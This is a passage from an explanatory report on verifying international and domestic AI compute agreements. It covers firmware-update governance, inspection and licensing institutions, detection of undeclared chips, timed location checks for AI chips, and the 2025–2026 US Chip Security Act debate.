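
A promise to use a device only for verification is weak if an update could let the device enforce rules. Designers can make the promise more credible, but each method has drawbacks.

Making updates optional removes the easiest way to impose new restrictions. Owners would install an update only if it benefited them, so the rules could become looser over time but not stricter. Aarne and Petrie point out that nobody could then force owners to fix security flaws. That limitation is tolerable for a device that only verifies, but its owner would still face pressure to update if verifiers rejected evidence from old versions.

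Hardware that has no means of blocking the chip gives stronger protection. The recorder could receive a copy of the data instead of sitting in its path, although an attacker might find it easier to feed false data to a separate recorder. Petrie and Aarne also describe a simpler interlock that would read data from a buffer without encrypting it. Avoiding encryption matters because a processor that controls the keys can cut a chip off from its cluster, even if it can't switch the chip off. Auditors would still have to confirm that the processor could only read from the buffer and couldn't hold up the data.

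The enclosure needs similar scrutiny, because a mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering is also an off-switch. A device meant only for verification could instead erase only its signing keys, which would leave the AI chip working.

Owners also need a way to check what they have been given. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues propose that owners could compile the firmware themselves from published source code. An owner could then look for blocking functions in the code and confirm that the approved firmware matched the published code. This would not reveal a switch hidden in the hardware, so physical inspections would still matter.

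Requiring several parties to approve firmware updates protects device owners only if the old firmware keeps working when the parties disagree. Suppose three rival states must all sign each update. If one refuses and the current firmware never expires, every device keeps running as before. But if firmware expires after three months, any one state can shut down all three states' devices by refusing to sign.

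Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring fewer states' signatures to extend the life of existing firmware. If one signature is enough, no state can threaten the others by withholding its own, but a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. If an extension needs two signatures, two states can threaten the third by withholding theirs. Each state might solve this by keeping its signing key in a device that numbers every approval and refuses to sign two that conflict, but nobody has yet worked out the details. Firmware that never expires avoids the problem. For a device that only verifies, the drawback is that some owners will keep running versions that no verifier trusts.

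## What institutions would each layer need?

A device can record a job, sign the record or block the job, but people have to decide who may read the record, whose signature counts and what should happen after a breach. They have more to decide with each layer.

### Observation: who may look, and at what?

A verifier needs the right to install a power meter or network tap and to come back to check it. Within a country, a law can grant that right. China's regulators already have some access of this kind. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that they can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers generative AI to the public. Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory during training. Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, has proposed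 giving evaluators such a place in American laboratories, but this was not US law when Zhao spoke in September 2026.

Between states, the agreement itself has to give inspectors access. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first. They hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the number of inspections needed.

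Scher and Thiergart write that more access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Chips that reported on themselves remotely would reduce the need for visits, but they would probably need better protection for their cryptographic keys than current chips have. A government that refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres therefore has to wait for the technology.

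Inspectors also need a list of what to inspect. Aarne and Petrie would register AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines those factories use, and send inspectors to a random sample of each. In a data centre, the inspectors would look for tampering, confirm that the registered owner still had the chips and check for unregistered clusters. In a factory, they would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips. The registry would also show whom to hold responsible when evidence from a chip pointed to a breach.

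The first version of the registry could come from a census based on manufacturers' records. Aarne and Petrie expect this to cover most data-centre chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own them and already keep records for export controls. A government could still press its companies to falsify those records. Whoever runs the registry must also define an AI chip and revise the definition as technology changes. Powerful gaming GPUs might meet a performance threshold, but Aarne and Petrie think the registry could probably exempt them, since inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice a state or large company using them at scale.

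States may fear that inspections will expose military or commercial secrets, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls the transparency-security trade-off. Even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal sensitive information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Confidentiality rules would have to specify which readings may leave a site, who may see them and when to delete them. Camera footage should show whether anyone touches the machines without revealing what the machines compute. For checks that require secret models or data, both groups suggest a shared facility much like the trusted cluster described earlier.

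### Attestation: whose signature counts?

Somebody has to issue and revoke device keys, sign firmware and publish reference measurements. A domestic regulator could leave those jobs with Nvidia, which does them now for its own GPUs, and appoint auditors to check its work. Rival states would probably want a joint body.

Aarne and Petrie expect such a body to adopt an interim standard based on existing technology and then work on a better one. They would have the parties justify each design choice to one another to guard against deliberate weaknesses. They point to speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

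The body would then have to supervise production. Aarne and Petrie suggest that factory machines should require its permission to make any other design. A different organisation would test the guarantee processors. Production lines would send them to randomly chosen test centres, and each major bloc would keep a representative on site. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so nobody could arrange to buy an altered batch.

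About one finished device in 1,000 would also go through much more detailed tests. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 altered devices and rises above 99 per cent for 5,000. Sampling at this rate would probably expose an attempt to equip a large cluster, but it would miss a handful of devices meant for stealing a model.

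Responsibility for revoking keys is harder to share. If a thief extracts a device's key, somebody has to announce that its signatures can no longer be trusted, and from what date. A state that could revoke keys on its own could discredit all of a rival's evidence, while a rule requiring every state's consent would let a cheating state protect its own compromised keys. A middle option would let any party suspend a key for a few days while inspectors examined the device, but require several parties to agree before revoking it permanently. If a chip needs valid attestations to obtain its operating licence, revoking its key also switches off the chip, so the owner needs the same right of appeal as under any other form of enforcement.

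### Enforcement: who can stop a chip, and who can overrule them?

Enforcement needs somebody to write the rules and somebody to issue licences under them. These should be separate offices, since an office that did both could change a rule to justify a refusal it had already made.

Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement for on-chip rules is a small group of major states that must all sign each update. More signatories would make abuse harder, but they would also slow changes, and the state most willing to take risks could block any new restriction. Smaller states could share one signature as a bloc. Majority voting would avoid the deadlock, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject a system in which the others could outvote them.

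Unless updates are compulsory, one state can wait until the others have accepted a new restriction and then keep using the old version, leaving it as the only state able to break the rule.

Licensing is also difficult between two rival states. If each state licenses its own chips, the licences do little to reassure the other. If each licenses the other's chips, each can shut down the chips its rival's industry depends on. If every licence needs both signatures, either state can stop all the chips. Ansari expects many states to refuse any arrangement that concentrates this power.

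Appeals have to be quick because the chips stop when the licence expires. Suppose a panel takes a week to hear an appeal from the owner of 10,000 chips. If the chips stay off during that week, an honest owner loses 1.68 million chip-hours. If they stay on, a dishonest owner can perform about 2.4 × 10^24 more operations at 40 per cent utilisation, roughly a quarter of Europe's threshold of 10^25. A week's delay might be tolerable for a rule about frontier training, but a month's delay would allow a whole training run of 10^25 operations.

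Officials may also face an emergency that cannot wait for a licence to run out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that if all the chips are in monitored facilities, each facility's operator can cut their power from a single point. A hospital or power grid may instead need its chips to keep running after the licensing office has lost its key. A smaller group of signatories could then issue a short-term permission, which the full group would review afterwards.

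The table shows one way to fill these roles. The entries for appeals and emergencies are illustrative.

| Role | Within one country | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect sites | Regulator, under a law | Inspectors from each state or a joint body |
| Keep the chip registry | Regulator, using manufacturers' records | Joint body, using national registries |
| Issue and revoke keys, publish reference firmware | Manufacturer, with outside auditors | Joint body, or manufacturers from each bloc |
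| Audit suppliers | Independent security laboratory | Resident representatives and separate test centres |
| Write the rules | Legislature or regulator | Council of member states |
| Issue licences | Licensing office | Several states signing together |
| Hear appeals | Court | Standing panel |
| Act in an emergency | Minister with temporary powers | A few states on call, with later review |

### How could a verifier find undeclared chips?

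Licences could stop missing chips from working, but the AI chips already in use don't need licences to run. Meters and signing keys don't help with chips the verifier doesn't know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to estimate the size of this problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Much of the rest could probably be traced with more work, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish which building it is in. In a separate effort that covered only large sites, Epoch AI identified facilities holding 15 per cent of the chips.

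Small sites are much harder to find than large ones, but they take longer to exceed a limit on training. The last column of this table assumes the same speed and 40 per cent utilisation as the earlier examples.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power | How it looks from outside | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Difficult to hide | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 29 days |
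| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The 10-megawatt dividing line comes mainly from one open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the data centres in that study. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents. Such a site could exceed Europe's threshold within a month.

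Stricter agreements are even harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities, but satellites can reliably find only sites at least about 600 times that size. Verifying compliance with a limit that low would have to rely on sales records, inspections and informants.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. The supply chain is narrow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors at a few factories could record nearly every new AI chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, the parties could try to cut off its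 supply of equipment.

Factory monitoring cannot find chips sold before it began. Those chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but a hidden cluster that can perform 10^25 operations in a month can still do so five years later if its owner keeps it running.

### Evidence that comes from people

People may know about a hidden data centre that no instrument has detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification, three of which depend on people. It argues that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that together they would cover each other's weaknesses.

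| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Closest view of the chip's work | Severe security problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Can be added to existing chips | Probably need a trusted cluster for analysis |
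| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and almost ready to use | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May need no cooperation from the other state | Difficult for third parties to check |

The first three layers mostly cover known data centres and need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state. The other three could start sooner, but they need institutions of their own. A whistleblower programme needs a confidential office to receive reports and, if the government is cheating, a safe place for the informant to go. Interviewers need the right to speak to engineers without their managers present.

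Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for front companies, unexplained buildings and AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. They compare this to how intelligence helps find undeclared nuclear sites, and cite Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor. The example also shows the risk that a state may act on its own intelligence before any inspector arrives.

The six layers are only "largely" independent. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. But if the same precaution can defeat all three, such as keeping the project small and its staff loyal, the chance could stay close to 50 per cent.

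### What happens when the records do not match?

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the point where a verifier detects a violation, and leave the response to future work. The response needs a procedure because a discrepancy can have several explanations. In the compute-accounting example, the 13 per cent of a month's computation left unexplained could mean a secret training run, a faulty meter or chips that ran less efficiently than the verifier assumed.

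The verifier could begin by replacing its own meter and comparing the new readings with the network records. If they still differed, the operator could provide maintenance logs and efficiency figures, which reveal little about its models. The verifier would then open a random selection of records and replay them in the trusted cluster. Inspectors would visit the site only if these checks failed to explain the difference. Each stage would require the operator to disclose more than the last, so an honest operator would reveal few secrets if the cause was a broken meter.

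The pattern of errors over time also helps distinguish faults from cheating. Faults should produce errors in both directions and at many sites, whereas a cheat will usually have too much unexplained computation and never too little. But the verifier can't wait too long for a pattern, because the procedure has to finish before the hidden work could add up to a prohibited run.

An operator might refuse to answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself and grounds for presuming that the operator was hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a cheating operator could stall at every stage.

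Inspectors should report what remains unexplained and how confident they are. Governments would then decide on the consequences, which could escalate from more frequent inspections to an end to chip sales. Scher and colleagues include sanctions and visa bans, and would allow members to disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Leaving that decision to governments makes it easier for inspectors to report a small discrepancy honestly, because a report does not automatically lead to punishment.

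### One country, two states or many

Ansari matches the 20 mechanisms in the survey to different political settings. Domestic regulation fits best with tools that exist or nearly exist, such as cloud records, identity checks on large customers and attestation through TEEs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before providing the chips.

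Cloud companies would have to share information to detect customers who split a large training run into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation in which a customer hides the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, by dividing it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Bank customers similarly split up payments to avoid reporting rules. Governments use the Financial Action Task Force to agree on common standards against money laundering and review each other's compliance. It could be a model for coordinating national rules without a treaty.

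A two-state agreement needs fewer signatories. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China on an executive council, with a technical body below it, and let each country make its own checks as well. Ansari considers remote attestation, supply-chain controls and chip location checks well suited to this setting. The weakness of such an agreement is that it leaves out other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years, and the UN board warns that developers could rent data centres in other jurisdictions.

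The United States and China are far from such an agreement. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was still not operating in mid-November, although officials planned to discuss how to warn each other and how to test advanced models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the leaders' meeting that week did not mention AI chips. Either side could one day use an incident channel to ask about a suspicious reading, but the channel gives neither a right to inspect anything.

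The accord reported by VOA commits the United States and nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A shared chip registry would suit that purpose, but it would not amount to verification between rivals, because China is not a member and has criticised such exclusive groupings.

A multilateral treaty needs the strongest evidence, because members must convince states that may lack the chip industry or intelligence service to check for themselves. Ansari lists on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, inspections and supply-chain controls as the core of such a treaty. Only inspections and some supply-chain controls are ready now, and the least mature of the others could take six to eight years or more.

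The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. It considers agreements to pool resources for a shared project already verifiable, and expects detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after those five years. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be feasible very soon, given enough political will. The estimates differ in large part because the Oxford group assumes that an agreement may have to cover military and intelligence work without exposing it. Governments are least willing to admit inspectors to such sites, so inspectors are a poor substitute for technology there.

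Ansari recommends starting with domestic rules, then moving to bilateral agreements and then a treaty. Starting with domestic rules makes sense for AI because the tools for them are ready first. Ansari also says that nuclear governance developed in a similar order, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons.

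### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari finds similarities between nuclear material and AI chips. Both have civilian and military uses, are expensive and countable, and come from supply chains with a few bottlenecks. A chip registry would do much the same job as the IAEA's accounts, and controls on lithography machines resemble those on equipment for enriching uranium.

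The IAEA is a precedent for verification but not for operating licences or off-switches, because it works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Uranium and plutonium are also radioactive, so detectors can find them at a border, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. A stolen model is even harder to contain, because a thief can copy its weights. For undeclared sites, Ansari points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose rules provide for challenge inspections.

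The nuclear comparison is weakest for monitoring how chips are used. Nuclear inspectors can learn a great deal by confirming that material is still where its owner declared it. But a chip can switch from an approved job to a prohibited one in minutes while staying in its registered rack, behind an unbroken seal. An agency for AI would need the IAEA's methods to keep track of the chips, plus the taps, signed records and replays described earlier to find out what the chips were doing.

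## How does location verification work, and where has US policy drawn the line?

Location is the one claim about AI chips that the United States is close to requiring exporters to verify. The main reason is smuggling. US rules bar the export of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached the country illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents.

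AI chips smuggled to China are often first sold legally. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that a shell company imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few resources to trace these shipments. Location verification would give it evidence from the chips themselves of where they are.

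### Turning a delay into a distance

The leading method relies on a landmark, a trusted server in a known place. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number it has not used before and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in attestation, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
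4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Step 4 works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most:

(300,000 × t) ÷ 2 kilometres

If a signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, whatever equipment its owner uses. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the limit falls to about 1,000 kilometres if the signal goes through fibre all the way. An owner who sends the signal by radio for part of the route could keep the chip farther away than that.

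The chip is usually much closer than either figure, since cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. A verifier could subtract the normal signing time to get a tighter limit, but that limit would be too low if the owner had found a way to sign faster. If chips of a certain type normally take 4 milliseconds to sign, subtracting that from the 10 milliseconds gives a limit of 900 kilometres at the speed of light. If the owner's chip can sign in 1 millisecond, the true limit is 1,350 kilometres.

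For example, a landmark in Singapore could check a chip that is supposed to be in a licensed data centre across the strait in Johor, southern Malaysia. The nearest part of mainland China or the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a valid reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in either place. A reply after 30 milliseconds is consistent with any distance up to 4,500 kilometres, which includes Shenzhen and Shanghai. But it does not prove that the chip is far away, because the chip could be in its proper rack in Johor behind a congested network.

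Landmarks have to be closer to the chips in countries that border China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond. Adding landmarks helps because the chip must be within the maximum distance of each one.

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips because, as Transformer notes, GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The timing method also discloses less than satellite positioning. It limits how far away the chip can be without giving its address, and the chip doesn't have to send any of the data it is processing.

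### How an owner could fool or avoid the check

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports mandatory tracking, points out that extra delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, and that an unusually large area would itself look suspicious. A smuggler also can't fool the check by having a computer near the landmark forward each challenge to a chip in China, because the signal would still have to travel there and back.

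This protection fails if someone extracts the chip's key. A small computer next to the landmark could then sign the challenges while the real chip operated in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel think an adversary with physical access to the chip could extract the key. They propose identifying each GPU by its distinctive hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

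The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that they would still deter smugglers who supply large data centres, because the smugglers would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This seems right as long as each chip has its own key and each key is hard to extract. A flaw that let someone fake any chip's reply with the same software would remove this deterrent.

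A much easier option for a smuggler is to disconnect the chip so that it never replies. Missing replies may be the most common evidence of smuggling, but chips also fail to reply because they have broken, are in storage or have lost their network connection. If 200 of the 10,000 GPUs at a licensed data centre don't reply and repair records explain 150 of them, somebody has to visit and look for the other 50. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats the timed checks as a trigger for inspections.

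Each reply also gives evidence of the chip's location at only one moment. A chip that responds from Malaysia on Monday could be on a ship by Friday, so the landmark has to repeat the check, preferably at times the owner can't predict.

### What it would cost

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS report, Brass and Aarne found that timing methods were the most promising approach and thought a software-only version was feasible in the near future. They estimated that this version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

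Transformer reports a higher estimate, also from IAPS, in which a worldwide system might need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates can't describe the same system. The lower one would make sense for a small network or one that used existing servers. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, which Transformer describes as successful, used existing landmarks hosted on Google's cloud service.

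The demonstration is good evidence that chips already on the market can take part in location verification, but weaker evidence that the method would withstand an owner trying to defeat it. The cost of the servers is unlikely to be the deciding factor, since the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's middle estimate would be worth about $20 billion at $30,000 per H100.

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It judged each method on whether others could verify its results, how accurate and secure it was, and how easily a verifier could repeat it. It found timed checks and physical inspections the most feasible. Timed checks were more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and also more robust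 than inventory software, video inspections, or having owners mail chips to an inspector.

Timed checks are also more cost-effective than inspections, and the advantage grows with the number of chips. An inspector has to travel to each site, whereas a landmark server can check thousands of chips in a day. CSET therefore recommends a timing system, with a small number of inspections to investigate suspicious results.

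CSET is more cautious about the benefits than many supporters of tracking. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and believes the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive rather than stop it.

Chips can change hands several times, and a seller may not know where the next owner has taken them, so CSET would make one body (BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party) responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, so that BIS could see which worked before deciding whether to require one.

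### What a location leaves out

A chip's location does not show what it is computing. The signature and the delay would be the same whether the chip was training a prohibited model, predicting the weather or sitting idle.

Location verification does not identify the person using the chip. IAPS's guide to near-term methods separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its end user and end use. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a critique from May 2025, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

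This is a serious gap, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without smuggling any. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that cloud services supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power before the Commerce Department issued a new rule in November 2026. All of those chips could have been at their licensed locations. The rule caps how much computing Chinese firms can rent and requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ChinaTalk warns that the rented computing might move to data centres in the United States, which the rule does not cover.

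Under an agreement on AI training, location checks could help a verifier keep track of declared chips, but not find out what those chips had computed.

### From Foster's plan to the defence bill

The US debate began with a plan that included both verification and enforcement. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, proposed rules that would require exporters to track AI chips and prevent chips without a proper licence from booting. The second requirement would have been an operating licence of the kind discussed earlier.

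The Chip Security Act contains only the first part. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with co-sponsors from both parties, including Foster. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The text required a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, but the mechanism did not have to be technical. The Commerce Department could choose among about four kinds, including regular inspections at the buyer's site and timed location checks (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

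In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised version as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. It lists the options in more detail:

- **Audits.** Somebody periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved site.
- **Company assurances.** A US-based company, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips. A US-based company must also show that it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal.
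- **Timed location checks.** A trusted landmark questions the chips, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods.** The department can accept anything that shows, with significant confidence, that nobody has illegally diverted the chips.

The bill calls the company assurances "attestations," but these are statements by people about their inventory, so a cloud company could comply without any of its chips signing anything. The department could also vary the requirements by region and company, depending on the risk of smuggling.

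The deadlines have become longer since the first version:

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Compulsory, with rules due in 180 days | Compulsory, with rules due in one year | Optional, with rules due in one year |
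| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adoption of the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the June deadlines became law in December 2026, the department would have to recommend mechanisms by July 2027, propose regulations by about September and finish them by December. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman notes that the department could act sooner than these deadlines require.

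Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could prepare for them. Companies might prefer inspections because they require no new technology, but the criticism is reasonable. Inspections on a published timetable would be much less useful than random ones.

The June text would also let the department record each exported chip's location and user, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman thinks this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The record would resemble the chip registry that Aarne and Petrie propose, but it would leave out chips in the United States, which none of the Act's requirements would cover.

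The Act would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the spending that Congress would need to approve for the March version at $12 million through 2031.

By early December 2026, the Act had not become law, but its chances looked good. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. According to people familiar with the talks, the negotiators had made few changes to the Act, but they had not yet released the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but they have passed one every year for half a century.

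### Does the Act rule out kill switches?

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Geofencing makes a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area. Both are enforcement, even if the geofence relies on the same timed check that a verifier would use.

Under a clause in the June amendment, the Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the department to require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

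The June wording prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require a kill switch, but it does not ban one, and it leaves the department's powers under other laws unchanged. Some supporters overstate this protection. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Act, argues that the text explicitly forbids backdoors.

This difference matters because of another part of the amendment. When the department assesses stronger mechanisms, it must examine ways to prevent tampering and may examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips. A licence that stopped a stolen chip from running would fit that description, and the department could then require the mechanisms it judged appropriate. A court might decide that the clause on kill switches ruled out such a requirement, but the text does not settle the question. Congress could settle it by stating that the department may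 not require any mechanism that disables or slows a chip.

Foster still wants to do what the Act leaves out, and plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which someone would have to verify before the chip could connect. The two halves of the 2025 plan would then be separate bills, so a member of Congress could support one without the other. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook makes the same division between oversight and rule enforcement.

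### Supporters, industry and Beijing

Supporters see tracking as a way to make existing export controls work. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has said that every chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. The conservative Heritage Foundation argues that the Act protects privacy because companies would report possible smuggling without handing over customers' data.

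The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, has opposed the Act. In July 2025, it and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a review of their technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

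That objection has become hard to sustain. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures ("yeah, of course we can do this"). They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the conversation. Nvidia's products are stronger evidence, because the company now sells chips and gives away software that do much of what the Act describes.

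The Tech Policy Press critique argues that large-scale tracking may be impractical because chips sit inside servers in complex and often opaque data centres. It also warns that owners could fake locations, that tracking features could introduce new vulnerabilities, and that false alarms would burden honest companies. Other critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The government abandoned it after security experts argued that criminals could exploit the same opening.

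The comparison to the Clipper Chip is weak for the basic method, because the Clipper Chip gave the government access to the contents of messages, while a location check needs only a signature on a random number. But any new firmware can contain mistakes. The June text partly addresses this risk by requiring the department to consider whether stronger mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities.

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location verification features could serve as backdoors for American access to secure systems. Nvidia denied this. It had said earlier that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and had argued against adding either to GPUs.

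The regulator's suspicion combines locating a chip, reading a customer's data and stopping the chip, but these abilities are technically separate, and a chip can allow the first without the others. Locating a chip requires a signed reply, reading data requires access to memory or traffic, and stopping the chip requires control over its firmware or a circuit it depends on.

However, foreign buyers have some reason to worry that location verification may lead to remote enforcement. IAPS's 2024 report suggested that regulators might in future remotely lock chips found in restricted places. Foster's first plan included a similar power, and, as explained earlier, a firmware update could add such a power to existing chips.

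Nvidia fears that it will lose customers because of such doubts. Transformer also reports an argument that mandatory tracking could push foreign governments towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although those suppliers were well behind in quality and scale. To address this risk, the June amendment would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if the department's other export powers had not dealt with the foreign competition. The department would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before any waiver.

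### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

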